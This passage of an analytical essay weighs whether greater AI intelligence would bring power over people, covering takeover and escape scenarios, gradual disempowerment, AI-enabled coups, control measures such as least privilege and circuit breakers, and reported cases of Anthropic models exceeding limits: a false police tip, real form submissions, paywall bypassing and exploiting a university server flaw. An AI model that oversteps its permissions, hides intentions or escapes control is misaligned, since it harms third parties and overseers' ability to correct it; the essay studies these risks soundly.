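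AI improved much faster at Go. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, it went in one year from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero started without any human games and surpassed every human player in three days. But its training relied on hardware and algorithms that people had spent decades developing. Vinding makes this point about a similar program, AlphaZero, in *Why Altruists Should Perhaps Not Prioritize Artificial Intelligence*. He adds that AlphaZero was beatable, since it lost 40 of 100 games of Go and drew 72 of its 100 chess games against Stockfish.

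The human range can look wide or narrow, depending on whether we measure it in years of research or days of training. Vinding is right that people differ enormously in some skills. His ceiling for chess is less reassuring, because very strong players draw most of their games with each other, which keeps their ratings close together. A program rated 700 points above Carlsen can beat a grandmaster even after giving up a knight.

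### Why humans dominate chimpanzees

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* attributes humans' dominant position to their having a slightly larger set of mental abilities than other animals. Yudkowsky made the same comparison in 2017 to answer the AI researcher François Chollet, according to the forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, develops it in the 2025 Clearer Thinking interview *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, but humans have walked on the moon, and chimpanzees don't write even poor scientific papers. Soares infers that intelligence has thresholds, where a modest improvement in a brain makes an enormous difference to what its owner can do, though nobody knows where the next one is.

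According to *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, the computer scientist Ernest Davis rejects the assumption that a large gain in intelligence must bring an equally large gain in power. David Chapman makes a similar objection from human history in *Better without AI*. He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the technologies that made them much more powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago. He adds that an increase in human intelligence almost certainly didn't cause the industrial revolution.

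Chapman exaggerates how weak early humans were. They had fire and spears, and they had reached Australia by about 50,000 years ago, while chimpanzees never left Africa. But he is right that human power grew fastest while human brains hardly changed, so intelligence alone can't explain that growth.

Vinding attributes humanity's advantage over chimpanzees to two developments that he calls "zero-to-one" steps. Humans acquired symbolic language, which let them store and improve ideas, and they began to build on their ancestors' inventions. Both steps depended on an unusual readiness to learn from others and cooperate with them. Individual brains mattered less than the exchange of ideas between people, and chimpanzees even beat people at some tests of working memory. Vinding thinks nobody can repeat these steps. An AI could improve on physics, but people have already gone from having no physics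 to having some.

This account has wide support. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Concept 3* also attributes human dominance to the ability to create and pass on culture, citing the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. But an animal needs a suitable brain to absorb culture. Chimpanzees that psychologists raised in human homes never acquired anything like a human child's language or know-how. Chimpanzees also had as much time as humans to develop technology. The comparison suggests that human intelligence was necessary for human power but produced it very slowly.

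Vinding also argues that people could understand a superintelligence far better than chimpanzees understand people. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks goldfish can't understand humans mainly because they can't think abstractly at all. Humans can think abstractly, and they already know a good deal about physics, economics and game theory that would apply to any mind. This is a good reason not to treat a future AI as magic, but a weak reason to feel safe, because people who understand the rules of chess and a chess program's aim still lose to it.

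The fact that one leap can't happen twice doesn't rule out a different one. If Soares is right about thresholds, someone still has to explain what an AI past the next threshold could do that people can't.

### Copying, speed and shared learning

One answer is that AI systems could do what human societies do, but much faster. Levy, in *The Earthling's Secret Weapon*, argues that AIs which rely on processing power alone, without culture, are unlikely to outcompete humans. That is plausible for an isolated machine, but developers train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, so these systems start with much of what took humanity thousands of years to learn. They don't get all of it because, as AI Impacts points out, people also pass on knowledge through habits, customs and objects, such as a factory whose owner couldn't explain how everything in it works.

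AI systems could also share new knowledge more easily than people can. Raising and training a human scientist takes more than twenty years, and the scientist's students then have to learn the same things again. A developer can copy a trained AI onto as many machines as are available. If further training teaches one copy a new skill, the developer can give it to the others by copying the changed network. However, each copy needs chips and electricity. Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, so a thousand of them may be less useful than a thousand different experts.

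Speed would add to the advantage of numbers. MIRI asks readers to imagine, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock and think 10,000 times as fast as people, which would give them about 200 years of thinking every week. MIRI bases this speed partly on transistors, which switch at least ten million times as fast as neurons fire. That comparison is weak evidence, because one thought may take far more transistor switches than neuron firings, but AI systems already write much faster than people.

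Thinking is only part of most work, though. If a share w of a project consists of waiting for experiments or construction, and thinking becomes s times as fast, a rule that computer scientists call Amdahl's law gives the overall gain:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (w + (1 − w) ÷ s)

Suppose s is 10,000. A project will finish only about 5 times as fast if waiting takes up 20% of it, and about 99 times as fast if waiting takes up 1%. MIRI accepts that testing would be a bottleneck, just as a car that is 100 times faster doesn't make a shopping trip 100 times shorter. But it expects fast thinkers to reduce the waiting. Google's programmers test several designs a day because tests are easy to run, while engineers who build space probes plan carefully and simulate as much as they can. An AI could plan and simulate every project as carefully as those engineers do. It could also choose to work with very small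 machines or microbes, which allow quicker experiments.

AI Impacts uses the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to explain why one superhuman mind might still achieve little. The project took about 100,000 people several years, even though the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann worked on it. Someone who expects an AI slightly cleverer than a person to produce better weapons than a whole society is therefore wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

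Copies and speed could close much of this gap. Ten copies that each thought 10,000 times as fast as a person would do as much thinking as 100,000 people. But they wouldn't have 100,000 pairs of hands, and most workers on the Manhattan Project were building and running factories. Katja Grace, who wrote the AI Impacts essay, considers the total quantity of AI thinking crucial. She thinks AI systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, but systems that together were as capable as a million modern civilisations probably could.

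### Diminishing returns

More thinking doesn't help with every problem. Hanania gives the extreme example of making Xi Jinping resign, move to America and dream of playing cornerback for the Kansas City Chiefs. No amount of intelligence on any familiar scale would help someone do this.

The outcomes of less absurd political plans are hard to predict. Programs became superhuman at chess by playing an enormous number of practice games, which worked because the practice game was identical to the real one. An AI trying to control a country would have to practise on a model of the country. It could check the model's accuracy only by testing it in the real world, which it would not yet control. Hanania doubts that such models would be much good. Epidemiologists, for example, struggled even in hindsight to explain why some countries had more covid cases than others.

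Extra ability barely improves forecasts of some systems, because small errors grow quickly. If the error in a forecast doubles every day, halving the initial error makes the forecast useful for one more day, and reducing it a thousandfold adds only about ten days. For this reason, AI Impacts thinks AI probably couldn't predict the weather much further ahead than people do. Politics might be similar, but nobody knows how quickly errors grow in political forecasts.

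An agent might not need long forecasts if it could improvise. Hanania considers an AI that has no master plan and outwits whoever is in its way. He argues that every step would be harder than the last, since deceiving a few engineers is poor preparation for taking over a state, and that delay would give people time to adjust and to build rival AIs. He thinks a sufficiently intelligent machine might foresee this and settle for making its company more efficient.

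Part of this reply is doubtful, because success also brings resources. Stalin's tasks became larger as he rose, but each victory left him with more supporters and fewer rivals. A schemer also only needs to predict events better than its opponents. AI Impacts counts competitive tasks among those with the most room for superhuman performance, since doing better stays valuable as long as the other side is still competing.

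AI Impacts has other reasons to doubt that intelligence would be an overwhelming advantage:

- Some tasks leave little room for improvement. If forks are already 95% as good as they can be, no designer can make one that is twice as good.
- People will have AI tools too. A scheming AI would face humans equipped with systems that might be nearly as capable but have no goals of their own.
- A lead in intelligence need not grow into a lead in power. If Charlotte is cleverer than David but he has more money and allies, nothing guarantees that she will overtake him, even in the long run.
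- Corporations already do things far beyond any individual's ability, pursue goals that differ from most people's and seek power. They cause problems, but humanity has kept them more or less under control.

Corporations are a particularly useful example because they are agents beyond the range of individual humans. But AI Impacts also notes that corporations consist of people, who can restrain them from inside, and that they may be less intelligent or less single-minded than an AI would be. A group of AI copies with the same goals might contain no whistleblowers.

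### The case that returns stay high

Yudkowsky and Soares accept some of these limits in *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They agree that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that greater intelligence may not always translate directly into greater power, and that abilities can plateau. But they deny that the plateaus will happen to lie near the human level. They point out that chimpanzees and humans both have limits, yet humans dominate chimpanzees.

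MIRI explains why AI progress is unlikely to stop at human ability. Evolution could not enlarge the brain much further without widening the birth canal so far that women would have trouble walking. But engineers can sometimes get ten times as much computing power by connecting ten times as many chips. People are also poor at some skills that science requires, such as mental arithmetic, because evolution didn't select for them.

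These are good reasons to expect AI to surpass people at many cognitive tasks. The further claim that it would defeat them rests mainly on its having better technology. MIRI expects a superintelligence to win a war for the same reason that a modern army would beat an eleventh-century one. A superintelligence could also prepare many attacks at once, and only one would have to succeed. It wouldn't need to forecast elections or win over the Chinese Communist Party, so this argument avoids most of Hanania's objections. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% if governments don't respond aggressively.

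In the comparison between armies, modern soldiers would win because of about ten centuries of accumulated knowledge and the factories that supply them. There is no reason to think they are born more intelligent than medieval soldiers. The example shows how much technology matters in war, but not how quickly intelligence can produce it. The AI would have to make centuries' worth of inventions in a short time and then get people or machines to build them.

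Vinding doubts that this could happen quickly. If everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would be no faster and power plants would produce no more energy. He writes that most machines and power plants already reach 15 to 40 percent of the maximum efficiency physics allows, so nobody can double their efficiency more than a couple of times. Computing power has also grown exponentially for decades without making economies grow faster.

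His point about efficiency applies more to economic growth than to harm. A new virus doesn't depend on engine efficiency, and a weapon only has to be better than the defences against it. But his example of people with an IQ of 200 shows why even a very intelligent agent would need time, unless the tools it required already existed.

### What the mathematical proofs show

In mathematics, AI has solved famous problems that the best human mathematicians could not. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (October 2026), OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Its models found the proof on 18 October, and a version that a computer could check was ready the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn a needle, in every dimension. Human mathematicians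 had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) describes another OpenAI proof, this one of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, it is extremely hard to compute an approximate solution even slightly better than the standard ones. The theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the conjecture, said that the proof contains a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with AI, followed in November. In December an OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology (GeekRadar, *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere*, December 2026).

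These results show that useful reasoning in mathematics doesn't run out near the level of the best humans. They also suggest that adding more people can't always make up for a lack of ability. Grace anticipated this in a footnote to the AI Impacts essay, writing that if no individual can solve a problem of a certain difficulty, society can't either, so an AI only slightly better than the best mathematician can surpass humanity as a whole.

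There is also evidence that many AI agents can work together on one large task. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (Axiom Math, October 2026) describes how dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's staff, took 24 days to turn a human proof of about 15,000 pages into one that a computer could check.

But none of these systems gained power over anyone by proving a theorem. OpenAI supplied the computers and decided what to publish, and a successful proof gave its models no money, votes or soldiers. Mathematics is also unusually well suited to pure thought. A proof checker can reject a mistake almost immediately and with few resources, so a system can fail thousands of times before it succeeds. In the terms of Amdahl's law, hardly any of the work is waiting, which faster thinking can't shorten. Someone plotting against a government lacks these advantages and also faces people who can hide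 information, change their plans or call the police.

Breaking into computers has more in common with mathematics than politics does. An attacker can often test ideas on a private copy of the software, then use one that works to get money or information. Hacking is the most plausible way to turn abstract skill into resources, because it depends less on persuading people.

### Observations that would favour each side

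The two sides make different predictions about AI systems that are much more capable than people but have not taken over:

| Area | If returns stay high | If returns diminish |
|---|---|---|
| Political forecasting | AI's lead over the best people keeps growing | AI levels off slightly above the best people |
| Negotiation and business | More capable AI wins even with less money | Money, reputation and contacts usually decide |
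| Laboratory science | AI needs far fewer experiments than people do | Discoveries wait for experiments and trials |
| Contests with people who use AI tools | AI acting alone wins easily | People with tools keep up |

AI Impacts describes what diminishing returns might look like. Advertisements would become much better, but resistance to them would soon become much better too. Brilliant AI prosecutors would face brilliant AI defence lawyers. After a short golden age, science would remain extremely fast only in fields where thinking had been the main obstacle, which would not include medicine.

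MIRI expects a hostile superintelligence to hide its abilities until it can strike decisively, so an AI's obedience wouldn't show that it was weak. This makes part of MIRI's position very hard to test in advance. Researchers can still measure what AI systems achieve on assigned tasks. For instance, they could give many models of different ability the same starting money and the same kind of business to run, then see how profits rise with ability. If a model far above the human level at reasoning earned hardly more than one at the human level, that would support Hanania. If profits kept rising steeply past the human level, that would be better evidence for Yudkowsky and Soares's view than their comparison with chimpanzees.

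## Could an AI do catastrophic harm without being a master strategist?

The last step of the argument about despots is that an AI could cause a catastrophe without being a strategic genius. This doesn't depend on whether power keeps rising with ability far above the human level, which nobody knows. To test it, we can look at what the genius is supposed to do and whether a lesser strategist could do comparable damage.

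In the film *Ex Machina* (2014), an android called Ava is kept in a locked room in a remote house. It works out what a lonely visitor wants to hear, gets him to open the doors and leaves him trapped inside. Skynet, the more famous computer in the *Terminator* films, owes its power more to authority than to cunning. It can start a nuclear war because the American military has already connected its weapons to the computer.

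Bostrom's *Superintelligence* contains a more careful version of the same picture, which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, summarises in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). Bostrom's machine has "cognitive superpowers" that let it improve its own design, break into software all over the world, manipulate people, make vast amounts of money, invent cheap and overwhelming weapons, and plan better than any human. It hides these abilities while it prepares, and acts openly only when nobody can stop it.

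A machine could also have one superpower and lack the rest. *AI as IA* (2025) notes that Bostrom allows for "domain-specific" superintelligences, which far surpass people in one field but are useless outside it. Such a system might excel at chemistry but be very bad at plotting against people.

Bostrom imagines an AI that is far more capable than humans and has a secret plan. Other writers have described ways an AI could cause disaster without one or both.

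### Hundreds of millions of copies

Karnofsky doesn't think the danger depends on superpowers. He imagines an AI that can do whatever a person working remotely from a computer can do, and asks how many copies its owner could run. He assumes that training the AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second:

total running time = 10^30 ÷ 10^14 = 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years

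The company could therefore run 300 million copies for a year with as much computing as it had used for training. That would be about 6% of the world's working-age population and more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces, including reserves. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, or find ways to run more copies on the same ones.

These figures come from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and they are very uncertain. The report's central estimate for running a copy is ten times higher than the figure Karnofsky uses, which alone would reduce the number of copies to 30 million. But its central estimate for training is higher too, and Karnofsky says that using all the central estimates would give more copies than his figures do.

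In Karnofsky's main scenario, people create most of the AI copies because it is profitable, and give them jobs throughout the economy, perhaps including operating robots and military drones. The copies mostly behave well until they see a chance to act together, like a population before a revolution. To survive the attempt, they need computers that people can't switch off. They might persuade or pay human allies to rent some, or make a company believe that its machines are doing their normal work.

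He thinks limiting an AI to a small number of copies wouldn't remove the danger. An AI that escaped from one company's computers could rent other computers, make money and copy itself, and the owners of the rented machines might mistake it for an ordinary trading firm.

The argument is weakest on coordination, which Karnofsky assumes to ask what would follow. The copies would have to want the same thing, agree on when to act and keep quiet until then. If each had only a one-in-a-million chance of giving the plot away each year, 300 million copies would give it away about 300 times a year. Karnofsky expects scattered incidents of this kind and thinks people would go on using AI anyway. That is believable when so much money is at stake, but only if nobody recognises the incidents as parts of one plot.

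He gives a similar answer to people who expect rival companies' AI systems to keep each other in check. He says a balance of power would not protect humanity if the AI systems on every side joined forces against it. This is true, but it again assumes that the systems would coordinate, which is what needs explaining.

Karnofsky shows that an AI wouldn't need superhuman ability to be dangerous, but his scenario still depends on a secret plan. Each copy of the AI needs only the skills of a well-paid professional, yet together the copies have to run a worldwide conspiracy, which takes difficult strategy. Sienicki and Sienicki warn against measuring an AI's capability by counting copies, because useful work often depends on local information, special tools and permission to use them. Three hundred million copies without the passwords they needed would be much less dangerous than a few thousand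 that had them.

### Authority handed over piece by piece

*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how an AI catastrophe could happen without a secret plan either. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people control them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they depend on people's work. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been there. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to workers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy.

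Suppose AI systems become better and cheaper than people at almost every job. Firms that insist on close human supervision fall behind firms that let AI make decisions. Young people stop training for careers they expect machines to take over, which makes the machines harder to replace. Employers pay taxes and meet safety rules when they hire people, but face few comparable costs when they use AI. As wages shrink, workers lose influence as consumers, and their strikes no longer put pressure on anyone. The companies that profit from these changes use their money to influence the laws that might have restrained them.

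*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes two degrees of loss. In the milder case, people may be richer than ever from investments or government payments but have little say left in what the economy produces. In the worse case, they can't afford necessities because AI systems can put land and energy to more profitable uses.

Stalin needed officials, police and soldiers to carry out his orders, and peasants to grow the state's food. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that even the most murderous governments have depended on people, which gave people some influence and meant that a system that failed to meet basic needs would eventually collapse. A state that used machines instead of people would not have that limit.

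The AI systems in this scenario don't have to outwit anybody, but they do have to be very capable, since a firm won't replace its managers with AI systems that do the job worse. *Gradual Disempowerment* is therefore a good example of how AI could be dangerous without being strategic, though it would still need to be intelligent. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) looks at a wider class of gradual losses of control, in which small disruptions accumulate until society is too fragile to withstand a shock. It lists the competence of the AI systems involved as "variable", and doesn't attribute the disaster to any single agent or event.

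War could speed up the handover. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that fighting makes speed and scale more valuable, so armed forces give AI systems more information, more options for action and a larger role. A long war also depletes staff, and AI may fill the administrative jobs they leave. If such a system had harmful goals, the people around it would be less able to intervene. The paper acknowledges that these steps need not increase the danger if commanders keep the right to approve or override decisions.

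Critics of the gradual scenarios doubt that the process would continue to completion. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people steadily lose influence. For much of that time, people would still have votes, money and armies, and could use them to slow the process. *Gradual Disempowerment*, however, argues that each remaining source of influence would come under pressure from the others. For example, a government that relied on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters who wanted to restrict them.

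The reply gives a reason why resistance would be difficult, but not why it would fail everywhere and permanently. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the arrangement, and that delegation becomes an existential loss only if those ways disappear too. For that to happen, many separate decisions in many countries would all have to go in the same direction.

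### A loyal workforce for a few people

People trying to seize power have often failed because others would not cooperate. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing official, as chancellor. Civil servants refused to carry out his orders, workers held a general strike, and his government collapsed within days. An AI workforce might not refuse orders or go on strike.

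*AI-enabled coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, focuses on how AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state or a company's chief executive could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that person. Someone inside an AI company could secretly train its models to be loyal to a small group, and the loyalty might go unnoticed as governments and armies adopted the models. A few people might have sole use of the most capable systems, which would help them plan a coup, break into computers or design weapons before anyone else could respond.

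The AI in these scenarios doesn't need goals of its own, because a person supplies the malice. The AI replaces the large, obedient organisation that every despot has needed. The evidence about Hitler and Stalin is more directly relevant here than to a machine acting alone. Kaltenbrunner could take over Heydrich's post without special brilliance because the police obeyed him. Likewise, a dictator with an AI police force would need it only to serve competently.

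Such a police force doesn't exist yet, which is the main reason to doubt the scenario in the near future. Software can replace clerks and analysts, but as long as people carry the guns, they can refuse to use them. A plotter would have to wait until robots did much of the work of soldiers and police, or use AI to persuade or deceive enough of the people who still did it. Meanwhile, rivals would be acquiring their own AI systems.

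The plotter also has to trust the AI. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that a plotter can't easily use other people to control the AI during a coup, since the coup is meant to bypass those people. If the AI had different goals from the plotter, it could keep the power for itself and become the ruler without having planned its own rise.

### Limiting power instead of intelligence

If access and authority make AI dangerous, people can reduce the danger by withholding them. Narayanan and Kapoor propose this remedy in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and regard power as the property that matters for AI's effects. People can restrict a system's power even when they can't predict how capable it will become.

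Their methods are mostly familiar from other industries. Companies can audit and monitor their AI systems. They can install circuit breakers, which automatically stop a system when it goes outside set limits, just as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. They can also follow "least privilege", which means giving each program only the access its task requires. For example, an AI that answers questions about customers' bills doesn't need to be able to change them.

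Narayanan and Kapoor prefer this kind of resilience to nonproliferation, the policy of restricting powerful models to a few trusted groups. The coup scenarios support their preference, because a group with sole access to the best AI would be in the strongest position to misuse it.

They also think there is time to respond, because regulation and institutional habits delay the adoption of AI in critical industries, often by decades. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that benefits and harms arise when people deploy a system, not when they develop it. Governments and companies therefore have many opportunities to intervene, even if AI learns to improve itself.

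In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens objects that slow early effects don't show that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. A new kind of agent might also spread slowly at first. The objection weakens the comparison with electricity but not the advice about access, and oliviahelens accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be correct.

*Gradual Disempowerment* poses a more serious problem for them. It predicts that firms which keep tight control over AI will lose to firms that don't, so the limits would weaken just as AI became more capable. Driverless cars are a counterexample, because carelessness hurt the business. After one of Cruise's cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023, California suspended its permits, and its owner, General Motors, later stopped funding the service. But a car accident is visible, and regulators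 were already watching. A trading firm or an army that gave its AI too much freedom might benefit for years before anything went wrong.

*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) uses a computer simulation to estimate how much outside constraints, such as required approvals, reduce the advantage of greater ability. Agents search for useful discoveries by testing one idea at a time. More able agents choose better ideas, but each test takes the same time for every agent. In a purely digital setting, a highly able agent finished about 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the steps also required outside approval, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. The advantage shrank because better choices don't shorten the wait for approval, which is an example of Amdahl's law.

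The simulation works out what follows from Luuk's assumptions, including that agents can't get around the approvals. It doesn't test a real AI. Luuk discusses the possibility that every complex system has a flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligence would find it. Limits on access would then be futile, and people would have to rely on the AI having good goals. Luuk replies that the AI would also need the access to exploit the flaw and would have to act before the defenders respond. This is a good answer for a well-guarded power station, but a weaker one for money transfers and cloud computing, where everything happens at machine speed. For those, Luuk recommends physical keys and approval by several people, so that software alone can't complete the most dangerous actions.

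### Effective power

Sienicki and Sienicki bring these considerations together in one expression:

effective power = F(c, a, r, d, k; η)

- c stands for the cognitive abilities that matter for the task.
- a is autonomy, the extent to which a system chooses and carries out actions without waiting for approval.
- r is access to resources.
- d is delegated authority, the decisions that people allow the system to make for them.
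- k is coordination and coupling, which covers how the system works with others and how far its effects can spread through connected networks.
- η (eta) is everything around the system, including institutions and safeguards.

F means only that effective power depends on these factors in some way. Sienicki and Sienicki give no units for measuring autonomy or authority, and don't say whether the factors add up, multiply or replace one another. They also don't assume that more of a factor always means more risk, since extra computing power could be used for monitoring. Readers can use the expression as a checklist, but not to work out which of two systems is more powerful when one has more ability and the other more authority.

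It also leaves out whether the system does anything harmful. A hospital's computer system may have great power over patients and use it only to help them. An account of harm must also explain how things go wrong and why the safeguards fail.

Two imaginary systems illustrate why the checklist is useful: a brilliant model that can only answer questions in text, and a mediocre model that runs the electricity supply for several countries.

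| | Brilliant model without tools | Mediocre model running the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | Far beyond the best experts | Below that of a good engineer |
| Autonomy | Answers, then stops | Acts all day without approval |
| Resources | The computer it runs on | Control over power stations and lines |
| Authority | None | Decides who gets electricity |
| Coordination | Acts only through its readers | One error can spread across borders |

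To compare them, somebody has to choose a formula. Luuk proposes one, in which I is intelligence, K is knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions a system is able to take. Each runs from 0 to 1:

impact = (I × K × C) + (K × C) + C

Suppose the brilliant model scores 1 for intelligence, 0.9 for knowledge and 0.05 for control, because people sometimes act on its answers. Its impact is 0.14. If the mediocre model scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, its impact is 1.28, about nine times as much.

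The result is limited as evidence because Luuk built the importance of control into the formula. If control is 0, every term is 0, whereas a system with no intelligence still has an impact of at least C. The calculation also describes only a single moment. If the brilliant model persuaded an engineer to connect it to the grid, its control would rise to 0.8 and its impact to 2.24, well above the mediocre model's. The brilliant model's safety therefore depends on how well people guard the connection, and a superintelligence might be exceptionally good at getting past them.

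Even without a connection, the brilliant model could do harm through the people who read its output. A malicious person might ask it for a plan, but their money, equipment and practical skill would limit what they could do with it. Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme failed even though the group had trained scientists and written sources.

The mediocre model could black out several countries in winter through a simple mistake. Switching it off might not help if the engineers who used to run the grid had left, or if their old equipment no longer worked. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore say that whether people can safely shut a system down depends partly on having an independent fallback.

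Even software without intelligence can do serious harm when people give it authority. Between 1999 and 2015, British courts convicted more than 900 local post office operators of crimes such as theft and false accounting, largely because a faulty accounting program called Horizon showed money missing. Horizon had no goals and could not reason, but it ruined lives because the Post Office and the courts believed its figures over people's testimony.

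### Serious harm, takeover and extinction

Horizon's errors were disastrous for its victims but didn't threaten civilisation. How much ability an AI needs depends on the outcome we are discussing. A takeover here means that an AI, or a small group using one, gains control that the rest of humanity can't reverse.

| Outcome | Ability the AI needs | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Serious harm, from which society recovers | Possibly very little | People connect it to something dangerous or trust it too much, and safeguards fail |
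| Takeover with human help | Human level or better at many jobs | People hand over authority or use AI to seize it, and nobody reverses this in time |
| Takeover against human resistance | Great strategic or technical skill, or huge numbers acting together | The AI gains resources that people can't take back |
| Extinction | Enough to keep operating without people | Every surviving community dies, wherever it is |

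The evidence for the top row is strong, since people have caused terrible accidents with machines far simpler than a language model. If an AI of modest ability controlled weapons or essential services, an error could kill a great many people. The argument about despots holds for this outcome, which does not require genius.

A takeover is much harder because it has to last. Errors don't usually produce lasting control, because they give others a reason and an opportunity to intervene. In the gradual and coup scenarios, the AI avoids this difficulty because people give it its position. An AI that had to win power from people trying to stop it would need to anticipate their moves, recover from setbacks and hide its intentions, so it would start to resemble Bostrom's strategist.

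In 2025 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, studied whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it.

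Even if an AI could launch all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads, the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter would probably not kill everyone, because people live in too many places. The team considered engineered diseases a plausible threat, but even a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive, and a few thousand could eventually rebuild the population. To prevent that, the disease would have to kill all but about one person in a million, including people who had isolated themselves as soon as they heard of it.

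Ordinary climate change would not cause extinction either, since some people could move towards the poles. Far more powerful greenhouse gases could make the whole planet uninhabitable, but somebody would have to produce hundreds of millions of tonnes of them without international monitors stopping it.

Vermeer concludes that to cause human extinction, an AI would have to aim at it, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while concealing what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. None of the scenarios his team studied could happen by accident. He doesn't consider the danger absurd, though, and thinks developers might unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities.

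His list supports Bostrom's picture more than the other outcomes do. An AI would need to be a master manipulator to persuade people to help with their own destruction and hide it from everyone else. It might gain control of missiles or factories just because a careless official gave it access, but an official can't give it the ability to survive without engineers, miners and power-station workers.

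*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that the RAND study left out loss of control. Once an AI ruled humanity, it could order some people to kill others, or give a small group a false reason to build weapons. Past genocides required no advanced technology. The AI could also take its time, because people would have no way to regain power.

The reply is right that extinction would be easier after a takeover, but the AI would first have to take over. It would also depend on human workers until machines could replace all of them, although it could use those years to make people build the machines.

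RAND found that extinction couldn't happen by accident, but it examined only nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. *Gradual Disempowerment* describes another possibility, in which nobody aims at extinction but people slowly lose the land, energy and food they need because AI systems can pay more for them. That would take no persuasion or concealment, but AI systems would have to be able to run the whole economy without us, and people would have to fail to stop them over many years.

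## What do today's AI systems show about ability, access and harm?

No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale of those scenarios. But some of the AI systems that now work on real websites and computers have done damage there, so we can ask how much of that damage came from their ability and how much from the access people gave them.

### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller AI models, sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carry them out, and one of those pages asked the public for information about the murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal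 Tests*, the page didn't describe a suspect.

Anthropic's instructions banned several risky steps, such as buying things, opening accounts and giving out anyone's personal details. But they "did not rule out form submissions", the company admits in a passage quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Anthropic thinks the model was producing sample content and not trying to deceive anyone.

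The false murder tip that Claude sent to Philadelphia police did little harm. It went to spam and never reached investigators, and Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that the police found no sign of a break-in or compromised data. Human review might have caught the tip even if it had reached investigators, because a person normally reviews tips before the police act on them, according to UA.News' *Claude sent Philadelphia police a false murder tip*. The delay is more worrying, because Anthropic did not discover the tip until 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, and did not tell the police until 7 October.

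Sending the tip took no more ability than filling in a form. It happened because the model had a live connection to a police website, no rule against submitting forms and nobody watching.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this case and several others, some of them on websites run by American government agencies. These are some of the others, as Search Engine Journal describes them:

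| Model | Assignment | What it did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fill in web forms, but stop before the final submission | Submitted several, expecting another confirmation page |
| An unreleased research model | Use a practice copy of a government form | Submitted the real form |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Get data from government websites | Reached public data that normally costs a fee |
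| Claude Mythos Preview | Do calculations with a university's public tool | Used a flaw to run its own commands on the university's server |

Anthropic calls the most common pattern "persistence", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026). The term describes a model that can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction when it should stop.

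The cases in the top two rows of the table took as little skill as the false tip. The case in the bottom row took real skill, and a model that couldn't find the flaw would have got no further. The model used its skill to turn a little access into more, which is how people who fear superintelligence expect it to gain power. Anthropic says all these cases had minimal real-world effects. That is the company's judgement of its own products, but nothing in the police department's account contradicts it.

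### Break-ins during security tests

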